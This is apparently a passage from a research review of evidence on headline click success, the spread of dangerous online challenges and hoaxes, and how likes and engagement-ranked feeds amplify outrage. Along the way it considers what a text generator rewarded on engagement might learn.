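Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, studied which kinds of words predict the winner between two headlines for the same story. They compared 24,333 pairs that shared an image. In their model, a headline with a negative-emotion word beats an otherwise identical one without it about 54.5% of the time. The figure is 56% for "I" or "my", 55% for "she", "his" and similar words, and only 46% for "we" or "our". Longer headlines did slightly better. Addressing the reader as "you" had no clear effect.

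Gligorić and colleagues also found no statistically clear effect of positive words, whereas Robertson and colleagues found that they lowered clicks. The two results are compatible, because Gligorić and colleagues' estimate was slightly negative too, and they recorded only which headline won, not by how much.

Predictions based on all these features were correct for 54.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Even among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences in click rate, they were correct only 58.3% of the time. The language model that Jung and An fitted to Upworthy clicks reached 86.5%. Its pairs were easier, but it also used the whole headline instead of checking for types of words. Much of what makes a headline win is probably specific to the story, such as which details the headline mentions and which it holds back. A generator rewarded on clicks could therefore learn a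 great deal that no list of viral features includes.

Simple writing also has a small effect. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) used a single index of common words, informal style, readability and length to score headlines from the Upworthy tests and from 7,371 tests that the *Washington Post* ran in 2021 and 2022. In one *Post* test, described in ScienceBlog's *Simple headlines attract more online news readers*, a headline about Meghan and Harry "spilling royal tea to Oprah" lost to one about them "talking to Oprah".

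Simpler headlines got more clicks at both sites. Shulman and colleagues compared the simplest and most complex headlines in each test and checked whether a larger gap in simplicity went with a larger gap in clicks. The correlation was 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3% and 0.05% of the variation in the click gap. The *Post* result is useful mainly because it comes from a conventional newspaper, several years after the Upworthy tests. The Upworthy result is fragile, since Gligorić and colleagues found no clear effect of readability in the same archive.

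Simplicity had a much larger effect in a survey experiment. Shulman and colleagues showed 524 people ten headlines and asked which they would select. The researchers had made some of the headlines either simple or complex, and included the rest for comparison. The simple versions attracted 69% of choices and the complex versions 44%. The effect may have been larger because experiments like this can use headlines that differ more sharply than the ones editors normally test.

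Professional writers, many of them journalists, showed no preference for the simple versions. They tried to pick the winner in each of six pairs of *Post* headlines and got an average of 3.09 right, about what guessing would give. Editors who rely on their own judgment may therefore seldom find the wording that gets the most clicks, a limitation that a generator trained on click data doesn't have.

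### How much a headline should withhold

Upworthy was best known for the curiosity gap, a headline that withholds information readers must click to get. In an early success, the site retitled a video whose original title gave only the speaker's name and the subject of family. The new title, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", drew 17 million views. This was not a randomized comparison, and experiments on curiosity headlines have had conflicting results. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier results comparing curiosity headlines with ordinary headlines or summaries, of which three were negative, two were positive and four were inconclusive or mixed.

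Aubin Le Quéré and Matias thought the results might conflict because researchers had sorted headlines into just two types. People tend to be most curious when they know something about a subject but not everything. They have no reason to care about a headline that reveals almost nothing, or to click on one that reveals everything. So the effect of withholding more information should depend on how much the headline already reveals.

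To test this idea, they scored headlines for concreteness, meaning how easily a reader can picture what the words refer to. They used existing ratings of individual words, on which "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62, gave names of people, places and organisations a 5, and averaged the scores within each headline. The results correlated reasonably well with human ratings of whole headlines (0.61). They then analysed 8,977 tests in which the image stayed the same. In their model, making one headline more concrete than the others changes the log-odds of a click by

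0.168 − 0.058 × (average concreteness of all the headlines in the test).

Greater concreteness raises a headline's click rate when average concreteness is below about 2.9 and lowers it when the average is above that. At the vaguest extreme, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a vaguer one. At the most concrete extreme, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one. Concreteness clearly helped in 8.7% of tests, clearly hurt in 50.9%, and made no clear difference in the rest.

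Even at a site famous for withholding information, about half the tests had headlines that were too specific to get the most clicks. A generator rewarded on clicks from a similar audience should become vaguer, but only up to the point where more vagueness reduces clicks. A developer who checks only whether the model writes more curiosity headlines could miss the reward's effect if the model was already vague.

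A headline can be concrete and still leave a curiosity gap. The headline about one little girl and five cartoons mentions things that are easy to picture but leaves out the answer. The study therefore supports a limit on vagueness more directly than a limit on teasing the reader.

### Other publishers, other years

The Upworthy tests included only people already on the site, many of whom had arrived through a link with a similar headline, so they may have liked teasing headlines more than most people do. *The curiosity effect* (Scacco and Muddiman, 2019) found that readers of nine local newspaper websites preferred headlines that summarised the story. Readers who want practical information, such as whether a road is closed, may have little patience for teasing headlines.

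Tests at other news publishers give the negativity result some support. Gligorić and colleagues say that their findings on positive and negative emotion agree with Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde's analysis of those tests, although the two studies disagree about headline length. The many papers on Upworthy provide much less independent confirmation than their number suggests, because they use the same archive and anything unusual about Upworthy's readers would affect them all. *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025), for instance, examined cognitive, motivational, emotional and grammatical features in that archive.

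Readers may also tire of a style. In Robertson and colleagues' regression, a headline tested one standard deviation later in Upworthy's history had about 27% lower odds of a click, a much larger difference than any they found for wording. They suggest that clickbait worked best while it was new. This is plausible because other publishers were copying the style, but changes in the site's layout, audience and editorial practices during those years could also explain the drop. Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised in 2015, saying that the site "kind of broke the internet", and Facebook announced in 2016 that it would show people fewer clickbait headlines.

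If readers do tire of a style, a generator rewarded by live readers would lose reward for using it and could switch to another style. But if the reward came from a predictor fitted to clicks from 2013 to 2015, the generator would keep getting high scores for headlines that readers had stopped clicking on.

Editors also tested only headlines they were willing to publish. The archive contains few headlines with, say, seven negative words, and almost certainly none that a model produced by searching for whatever scored highest. The average effect of one more negative word in a human headline doesn't show how readers would respond to headlines that far outside the usual range.

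### Clicks, sharing and trust

People rate clickbait much less favourably when researchers ask them about it than click counts would suggest. In Vijaykumar's *The clickbait paradox* (2026), 203 adults rated mock social media posts that were either true or false and written plainly or as clickbait. Participants said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, and even less likely if they were clickbait. They also judged clickbait posts less truthful and less credible. False content also lowered their stated engagement, but not their willingness to share.

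These were statements about invented posts, and people don't always do what they say. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* examined 25,600 tweets from four American news outlets and found that those with more sensationalist features received more favourites. It measured real behaviour but found only a correlation, so exciting stories could explain both the style and the favourites. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, but a randomized test with real readers is a better guide to clicks than either.

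Because click rates are low, a headline can also win even if most people dislike it. Suppose 1.0% of visitors click a plain headline and 1.2% click a clickbait version. The clickbait version wins even if the other 98.8% find it irritating, because irritated visitors are counted the same way as those who didn't notice the headline. The people put off by the style may also differ from those who click. In Vijaykumar's experiment, the drop in stated engagement was mainly among participants who knew more about how news media work, while those who knew less were more likely to find clickbait credible.

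The loss of trust can extend to established publishers. AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026) reports a study in which 55 Australian adults collected examples of online content. They marked 322 of 1,564 items as false, misleading or untrustworthy. Mainstream outlets with clickbait-style headlines were among the sources they named most often. The sample is small, and the participants were looking for misleading content, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary readers react this way.

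Publishers may be able to use a calmer tone without losing readers' interest. Trattner (2026), in *Disse nyhetene klikker vi lettest på*, reports that AI rewrites made news headlines seem less polarising to readers without reducing their interest. But a reward based only on clicks doesn't favour the calmer of two headlines that get equal clicks, and it doesn't penalise a generator when readers stop believing the publisher. In Vijaykumar's experiment, clickbait style reduced the credibility of true posts more than that of false ones, so publishers of accurate stories have the most to lose.

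## How dangerous challenges spread

A dangerous challenge is an online dare to copy an act that can injure the person who tries it. Taking part requires much more than clicking on a headline, because a participant has to perform the act, film it and post the video. Counts of clicks and shares don't measure how many people perform the act, which is the step that does the harm. Most online challenges are harmless, and the best data on how challenges spread come from a harmless one.

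### The parts of a challenge

The Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014 raised money for research into the nerve disease ALS. *Toward spreadable entertainment-education* describes how Mark Zuckerberg named Bill Gates, Sheryl Sandberg and Reed Hastings, who had 24 hours to tip a bucket of iced water over their own heads or donate $100. Zuckerberg then did it himself. Gates accepted on camera and named three more people. The campaign raised $115 million.

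Zuckerberg's Ice Bucket Challenge video showed people what to do, so they didn't need written instructions. Nominations put pressure on particular people, who knew that others were waiting to see whether they would respond. A hashtag gathered the videos in one place, where newcomers could see how many people had already joined. Participants needed only water, ice and a phone.

Many challenges are dares to anyone watching, with no nomination. Ng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Dance To The Challenge?*, describe the usual TikTok format as a dance or other action for users to copy, plus a hashtag. Klug (2020), in *It took me almost 30 minutes to practice this*, argues that TikTok's playful, loosely structured setting makes it easy to join in, though the title suggests that a dance can still take some practice.

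The audience seems to matter a great deal. *Factors Contributing to Adolescents’ and Young Adults’ Participation in Web-Based Challenges*, a survey, found two predictors of having done the Ice Bucket Challenge. The stronger was enjoyment or popularity, including the prospect of views and likes, and the other was a sense that so many people were doing it that it had become normal. These are self-reports about a challenge that respondents already knew had been a success, so they may overstate how much its popularity influenced them at the time.

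A text generator can write the dare, the caption and the hashtag. It can't supply the demonstration, which may be the most important part.

### Copying instead of sharing

Sharing a post takes one tap and passes on the same post, but people who copy a challenge make new videos and post them under their own names to their own followers. These copies remain if a platform deletes the original, and they can be safer or more dangerous than it. *Kiki Kills* (2018) presents a collection of videos from one dance challenge and a model that separates the dangerous versions from the safe ones.

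Platforms count shares of a challenge video, but an imitation appears in the data as just another post, and an unfilmed attempt doesn't appear at all. A video with a million views therefore gets the same engagement whether it has no imitators or a hundred injured ones. A generator rewarded on the engagement its own posts receive would gain nothing directly from imitation, but it could still learn to write dares if people enjoy watching, mocking or arguing about them.

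### Estimating transmission from nominations

Nomination games resemble an infection, since each participant passes the task to a few named people. Kucharski (2016), in *Modelling the transmission dynamics of online social contagion*, fitted a standard epidemic model to four such games in the United Kingdom. The model divides the population into people who might still take part (S), people who are currently taking part and nominating others (I), and people who have finished (R):

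dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which a participant recruits others, and 1/γ is the average time a participant spends recruiting. Early on, when almost everyone can still be recruited, each participant recruits an average of β/γ others. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R₀. The generation time is the average time between when a person takes part and when their recruits do.

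| Game | R₀ (95% interval) | Generation time in days |
|---|---|---|
| Neknomination, a risky drinking dare | 1.93 (1.57–2.35) | 2.04 |
| Ice Bucket Challenge | 1.93 (1.63–2.36) | 1.99 |
| No-makeup selfie | 2.47 (1.92–3.14) | 1.70 |
| First Facebook profile picture | 2.29 (1.70–3.22) | 0.94 |

If each participant at first recruits an average of 1.93 others (an R₀ of 1.93) and each round takes two days, one person leads to about 2 new participants after two days, 4 more after four days and 27 more after ten. Growth then slows because people take part only once. When 48% of the people who might take part have done so, each new participant recruits fewer than one other on average. Kucharski's model reached that point within a week or two in each game.

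The drinking dare and the Ice Bucket Challenge have the same estimated R₀, so the estimates don't show that danger helped or hindered transmission. But the intervals are wide enough that the true values could differ moderately, and the Ice Bucket Challenge had the support of a charity and many celebrities, which may have helped it spread.

Kucharski had no count of participants and used Google searches instead, though many people who searched for the Ice Bucket Challenge presumably did not take part. An earlier study in the *BMJ*, which Kucharski cites, followed chains of nominations starting from 99 well-known people and found a lower R₀ of 1.43, with a similar generation time of 2.1 days. If each participant names three people, an R₀ of 1.43 means that 48% of nominees take part, while Kucharski's 1.93 requires 64%. The lower figure seems more plausible for nominations alone. The higher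 one may include people who joined without a nomination, or reflect curiosity about the game.

Even a game with an R₀ well above 1 can die out if the first few nominees ignore it. Kucharski estimates that 48% to 60% of first participants would set off a large outbreak. This range comes from the formula 1 − 1/R₀, which applies when the number of recruits varies a lot between participants. If recruitment instead followed the Poisson distribution that Kucharski names, the chance would be about 78% for the Ice Bucket Challenge. Some challenges that could have spread widely will therefore fail by chance, so a collection of famous challenges doesn't show how far an average dare spreads.

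### One exposure or several

Kucharski's model assumes that each contact with a participant has the same chance of recruiting someone. People may instead wait until they have seen several others take part, which researchers call complex contagion. In *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, Sprague and House (2017) compared the two assumptions using search data for 26 photo fads, such as lying rigid in public places. In their complex contagion model, a person checks ten contacts and joins only if enough of them are taking part.

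Simple and complex contagion predict different early growth. In a simplified case starting from one participant, simple contagion grows as eᵗ and complex contagion as 1/(1 − t). At t = 0.5 they have reached 1.6 and 2 participants, which would be hard to tell apart, but by t = 0.9 the figures are 2.5 and 10. The complex model fitted 22 of the 26 fads significantly better because it could match both their sudden rise and their long decline.

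Near the start of the Ice Bucket Challenge, Sprague and House also used values fitted to the drinking dare to predict how searches for the new challenge would develop. They correctly predicted the week searches peaked and how long interest lasted. This is impressive for a model fitted to a different game, but it is only one forecast.

The search data don't show which assumption is right. Kucharski's simple model accounted for 98% of the variation in British searches for the Ice Bucket Challenge, and a burst of news coverage can also make searches rise suddenly. An experiment by Centola, cited by Sprague and House, is better evidence for complex contagion. Members of an artificial online community were more likely to take up a health activity after a signal that a contact had done so, and further signals made them more likely still. If dangerous challenges spread the same way, a generator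 would seldom start one with a single post, but it might if it wrote for hundreds of accounts.

### Comparing dangerous and harmless challenges

*Extracting time patterns from the lifespans of TikTok challenges* (Bonifazi, Cecchini and colleagues, 2022) used 6,005 videos to compare seven challenges that news reports called dangerous with seven harmless ones. The first four rows below show the paper's averages per video, and the last three show those averages divided by views.

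| | Harmless | "Dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,471,020 | 2,070,632 |
| Likes | 178,104 | 249,152 |
| Shares | 5,457 | 6,990 |
| Comments | 1,970 | 2,560 |
| Likes per 1,000 views | 121 | 120 |
| Shares per 1,000 views | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Comments per 1,000 views | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The dangerous challenges got about 40% more views and likes per video, but each view was no more likely to lead to a like, share or comment. On YouTube, by contrast, condemnation was associated with around 60% more comments per view.

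The extra views may not have much to do with danger either. Five of the seven "dangerous" challenges were listed for sexual content, and only two, involving fireworks and fights, for the risk of injury. TikTok had already removed the most dangerous challenges, so Bonifazi and colleagues couldn't include them. They also deliberately chose popular challenges that were in the news, so the sample is a weak basis for comparing popularity.

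Bonifazi and colleagues tried to measure imitation by linking two users whenever one liked the other's video and later posted a video for the same challenge. Harmless challenges had 1.05 links per participant, and dangerous ones had 1.03. A link doesn't prove that the first video inspired the second, since the later user may have seen the challenge elsewhere.

Dangerous challenges tended to grow later than harmless ones. Halfway through its life, the average harmless challenge had 172 of its eventual 397 participants, while the average dangerous one had 22 of 246 and gained most of the rest in the last quarter. In a second set of 175 challenges, 134 of the 150 harmless ones had a beginning, a peak and a decline, compared with only 2 of the 25 dangerous ones. Another 10 dangerous challenges stopped at or near their peak, and 11 faded without reaching one.

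Bonifazi and colleagues raise the possibility that TikTok's own removals could produce much of this pattern by cutting challenges off as they become popular. The results on lifespan are also inconsistent, since dangerous challenges lasted longer than the others in the first set (550 days against 405) but ended sooner in the second (365 against 523).

Challenges are also a small part of the risky material that teenagers post. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) identified 10,268 potentially harmful videos featuring teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. It classed only 254 (2.5%) as challenges, while 16.8% showed life-threatening risks outside that category. Teenagers evidently film dangerous acts even when no hashtag challenge prompts them.

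### Counting injuries

Doctors have clearly linked challenges to injuries, but nobody knows how many people attempt a typical challenge, so we can't calculate the risk. Nationwide Children's Hospital (2026) summarises a review of more than 20 years of studies in which many challenges had caused injuries or deaths.

Some of the clearest evidence of rapid imitation comes from a cluster of cases in Hamburg. Sennert, Schoof and colleagues (2026) report in *High-velocity trauma by social media* that eight children aged 12 to 14 came to one hospital within ten days in December 2024 after attempting the same challenge. Six had forearm fractures. The timing fits a fad that spreads in days, and such injuries are unusual in December. But eight patients might come from a dozen attempts or from thousands, and some of the children may have copied classmates without seeing a video.

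In the Tide Pod challenge of 2018, teenagers filmed themselves with laundry detergent capsules. But most people who swallow these capsules are children under five who mistake them for sweets, as *The Role of Primary Care Physicians in Curtailing Harmful Social Media Trends* points out. A rise in the total number of poisonings in poison-centre data could therefore have nothing to do with the challenge. Researchers need the patient's age and, ideally, a record of why the patient swallowed the capsule.

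### Hoaxes and warnings

A challenge can become famous with hardly any participants. WNYC Studios' *A Taxonomy of TikTok Panics* describes news reports about TikTok challenges as ranging "from real to overblown to completely made up". In early 2019, police, schools and parents warned that a frightening character called Momo was telling children online to hurt themselves, and these warnings spread the story much further than any participants did. British charities said there was no evidence that Momo had harmed anyone.

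According to news reports, the Blue Whale challenge set teenagers a series of tasks that led towards suicide. *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge* notes that there isn't enough evidence that the challenge existed. *An Investigation of the Portrayal of Social Media Challenges* (Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues, 2021) examined 60 YouTube videos and 150 tweets about it. It classed 83% of the videos and 65% of the tweets as attempts to raise awareness, mostly by warning people.

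They examined the same number of posts about the Tide Pod challenge, where mockery was more common than warnings. About 72% of the videos and 49% of the tweets criticised or made fun of participants. In many of the videos, a blogger pretended to be about to take part and then refused, so the video got views from the challenge without anyone doing it. But platforms had already deleted many posts about both challenges, so participants were probably more common than these samples suggest.

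A warning about a challenge may also encourage people to try it. About a quarter of the Blue Whale videos portrayed how someone might take part, and many showed pictures of supposed victims. Khasawneh and colleagues argue that this could make the behaviour seem more common than it is and encourage vulnerable people to copy it. They studied only what people posted, so they couldn't test whether anyone copied it. Even a doubtful story may attract real interest. *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* describes a girl who had contacted someone online about Blue Whale, although the people interviewed about her didn't know of her completing any of its dangerous tasks.

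Internet Matters' *TikTok explores effective responses to dangerous online challenges* reports that 83% of teenagers say they learn about challenges on social media. The figure doesn't distinguish between those who saw a dare and those who saw a warning about one.

Hoaxes spread when people share them, since there is little or nothing to copy. They therefore suit a text generator better than real challenges do. A generator can write an alarming message to parents about a nonexistent challenge without needing a demonstration, and a reward based on shares doesn't penalise this or any other false claim.

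### How little is known about wording

Dares have no equivalent of the Upworthy archive. Most of the content is video, and researchers have seldom recorded what the captions say. Bonifazi and colleagues collected data on each video such as its length, music and likes, but not the wording of its caption.

In *A content analysis of the Orbeez® Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok*, Schneider, Reedy and colleagues (2025) examined 125 videos connected with a toy-gun challenge. The videos had 255 million views in total. Text appeared in 78% of them, but only 26 included a specific call to action, and 15 of those asked viewers to follow the creator. Asking for follows is engagement bait (an explicit request to like, comment, share or follow), not a dare. The challenge evidently didn't depend on every video containing an explicit dare.

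Safety information was also rare. Only 18 videos mentioned any consequences, usually trouble with the police, and 15 showed a precaution such as eye protection. Likes, comments and shares came to 9.2% of views for videos with safety content and 10.4% for those without. With so few videos in the first group, the gap could easily be due to chance, and Schneider and colleagues didn't test it. They also didn't compare videos with and without a call to action, so its effect on engagement is still an open question.

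### The dare that Alexa found

In December 2021, a 10-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested a dangerous one involving an electrical outlet. Her mother was in the room, and the girl never tried it, according to NY1's *Amazon makes fix* (2021). The challenge had been circulating on TikTok since early 2020. Amazon said it fixed the problem promptly.

The evidence suggests that Alexa found existing text and read it out, rather than having learned to issue dares. Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl* quotes Alexa introducing the suggestion with the words "Here's something I found on the web". The source was reportedly an article warning people about such challenges (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous 'challenge' to child*, 2021). The system matched the girl's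 request to a description of a challenge and left out the warning around it.

A system can make this mistake without being rewarded for engagement. A search system that had never received feedback from users could repeat a dare from an online article if it didn't check whether the act was safe. A retrieved dare is also easier to stop than a learned habit, because Amazon could block a particular Alexa answer, but a model that had learned to write dares could invent new ones.

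## How likes and feed ranking reinforce outrage

If outraged posts get slightly more shares than other posts, writers may learn from their likes and shares to write such posts more often. Feeds may also show the posts to more people, which changes what everyone else reads and takes to be normal. These two processes can reinforce each other. A post that reaches ten times as many readers collects more likes even if each reader is no more likely to like it, and its writer mostly notices the total.

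### Learning from yesterday's likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues looked for this kind of learning in the tweet histories of 7,331 people (12.7 million tweets). Half were politically engaged and had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings. The other half were less politically engaged and had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

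The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets that people had labelled as outraged or not, instead of counting dictionary words. The classifier was about as reliable as expert human raters.

A regression then tested whether users posted more outraged tweets the day after their outraged tweets received more likes and shares. It controlled for each user's followers, tweeting frequency and outrage over the past week. It also controlled for feedback on other tweets, because people tweet more of everything after their tweets do well. When likes and shares on outraged tweets doubled, users expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Suppose 100 users who normally get 5 likes and shares per tweet each get 10 for an outraged one. If each would otherwise have posted one outraged tweet the next day, the model predicts two or three extra outraged tweets from the whole group.

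Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up over time, but a user's outrage would keep growing by 2.5% a day, and so double in a month, only if feedback kept rising too. The researchers also compared each day's feedback with the average for the previous week. Above-average feedback predicted more outrage in both groups, while below-average feedback predicted less outrage only among the politically engaged. If users respond to surprises, they would soon get used to receiving ten likes, and that number would stop increasing their outrage. Users with a longer history on Twitter did respond less to recent feedback.

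The link between yesterday's likes and today's outrage held when the researchers allowed for events on particular days, such as a scandal that grows over two days and produces both. It was also fairly specific to outrage. When they ran the same analysis on negative tweets in general, they found a smaller effect among politically engaged users and none among the others. Two experiments with 240 participants in a simulated version of Twitter are better evidence of cause, and in these, too, positive feedback for outrage led to more of it. But the simulated likes came from strangers the participants would never meet, so the effect may differ in size on real accounts.

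People also copy the tone around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics predicted, and likes affected them less. Likes may therefore most affect people whose networks are still fairly moderate.

### A rule for when to post again

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, fitted an explicit learning rule to people's posting. The rule comes from research on animals that press a lever for food, and it treats each post as a press of the lever. The user's only decision is how long to wait before posting again. Each wait, τ, is a random draw from a distribution with this average:

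average wait = e^(P − α·R̄)

Here P is the user's current policy, R̄ is a running estimate of the net reward per unit of time, and α is the learning rate. After each post, the user compares the likes received, R, with a reference level and then updates both P and R̄:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄·τ

new P = P + α · Δτ · δ

new R̄ = R̄ + α · δ

The term C/τ is the effort of posting, which is greater when posts come in quick succession. R̄·τ is the reward given up by waiting, so a user who could earn three likes a day gives up six by waiting two days. δ is the surprise, which is what remains after subtracting both terms. Δτ is the difference between this wait and the previous one, so the rule shortens future waits if a shorter wait went well or a longer one went badly.

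Suppose R̄ is 3 likes a day, C is 4 and α is 0.01. A user who waited three days last time now waits two days and gets 10 likes. The surprise, δ, is 10 − 4/2 − 3 × 2 = 2. Because the wait was a day shorter and δ is positive, P falls by 0.02 and the average wait becomes about 2% shorter. If the post had got only 6 likes, δ would have been −2 and the average wait would have become about 2% longer. For a fixed number of likes per post, the wait that maximises δ is √(C/R̄), so a user whose R̄ is four times as high should wait half as long.

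Lindström and colleagues tested the rule on over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. The rule described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, waits between posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8% to 18% shorter on the forums. In an experiment, 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other participants. They waited 10.9% longer between posts when their posts earned 0 to 9 likes than when they earned 10 to 19, which supports the idea that getting more likes causes people to post again sooner.

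The rule covers when people post but not what they write, so it doesn't show that anyone learns to be outraged. But timing alone can change what a feed contains. For example, an angry writer and a calm one might each post once a day. If extra likes shorten the angry writer's waits between posts by 18%, that writer will post 1.22 times a day. Angry posts will then rise from 50% to 55% of the total, although neither writer has changed their tone.

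Likes are also a weaker influence than the lever-pressing comparison suggests. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users timed their posts. The best models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at the recent pace regardless of likes. Frequent posters showed more signs of habit, so the people who post the most may be among the least responsive to likes. Most users also had little feedback to learn from, since the median user averaged about one like per post.

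### Overestimating other people's outrage

People who copy the tone around them tend to judge it as angrier than it is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) contacted people soon after they had posted political tweets and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and rated the authors' outrage. According to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*, the studies included 333 authors and 650 observers. The observers consistently rated the authors as more outraged than the authors rated themselves, but they didn't overestimate happiness.

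People who write posts may play down their anger when a researcher asks about it, which would make observers look less accurate than they are. That would less clearly explain why Brady and colleagues found more overestimation among people who use social media to learn about politics. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led participants to overestimate the whole group's outrage, and to believe that hostile communication was more normal and the two sides more extreme.

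A reader can therefore misjudge the norm even from a fair sample of posts, and feeds that rank by engagement don't show a fair sample.

### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for users with those a reverse-chronological feed would have shown them. The ranking favoured emotional tweets and hostility toward opposing groups, and users said the tweets it chose made them feel worse about the other side. Both sets were for the same people, so differences between users can't explain the result.

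The users didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose for them. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead. This reduced the anger and out-group hostility in the feed, but it may also have shown users more content that agreed with their existing views.

An experiment on the social network Bluesky found a similar pattern during the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. According to Northwestern University (2026), feeds ranked by engagement increased moral outrage and political content, and made users worse at perceiving social norms. MediaCat's *Study* reports that the engagement feed boosted contentious posts by 37% before the election and 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) adds that the feed made users think the country was more polarised.

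This distorted view may also affect what people write. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and those overestimates statistically accounted for an increase in their intention to post it themselves. Intentions are weaker evidence than actual posts, but the result suggests that a feed can encourage outrage in people who have never received a like for it.

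### Replies and the values that X amplifies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X shows people posts that fit their values. They surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. A language model identified the values each post expressed.

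For each person, the researchers ranked the 19 values twice, once by how much they mattered to that person and once by how strongly the algorithm favoured posts expressing them. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They did the same for the values in the posts that people liked, reposted and replied to in the next 24 hours.

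| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified, replication study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts whose posts fit their values reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties, so the mismatch arises when the algorithm selects from those posts. For Republicans, it is close to zero and changed sign in the replication.

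Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. In their account, when a Democrat argues with a post that offends their values, the algorithm counts the reply as interest and shows them more such posts. The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 did weight replies far more heavily than likes. Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, has supported part of this explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier told users that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to the rage bait they saw, and that X had since changed it.

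The study has little evidence about replies. It recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, from 149 people. Replies were 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies split between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say future research must test the mechanism causally. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the findings when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because most of the engagement was likes and reposts, and both were in line with users' values.

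There is also a simpler explanation for the gap between the parties. The algorithm most strongly amplified posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and it demoted posts about caring and concern for others. Conservatives tend to rank the first set of values higher, so an algorithm that amplified them for everyone would fit Republicans better even if nobody replied to anything. The study measured values rather than outrage, so a calm post about tradition counts as a mismatch for a user who doesn't care about tradition.

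### An experiment with 4,965 users of X

If engagement ranking makes people more hostile, hostility should fall when they stop using a ranked feed and rise when they start. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that tested both changes. The researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

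Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their opinions more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. But the switch had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The estimated effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation was −0.004 standard deviations, so the lack of an effect is not just due to a small sample.

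Turning the algorithm off had no clear effect on any political attitude. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially conservative activists, and they keep following these accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ranking by engagement simply makes people hate the other party. Milli and colleagues asked how particular tweets made people feel, and that feeling may not last. An algorithmic feed also contains a lot besides politics. In the experiment, about half of its posts came from entertainment accounts, compared with 42% in the chronological feed. Still, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that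 moving hostile posts up or down a feed changed how people felt about the other party.

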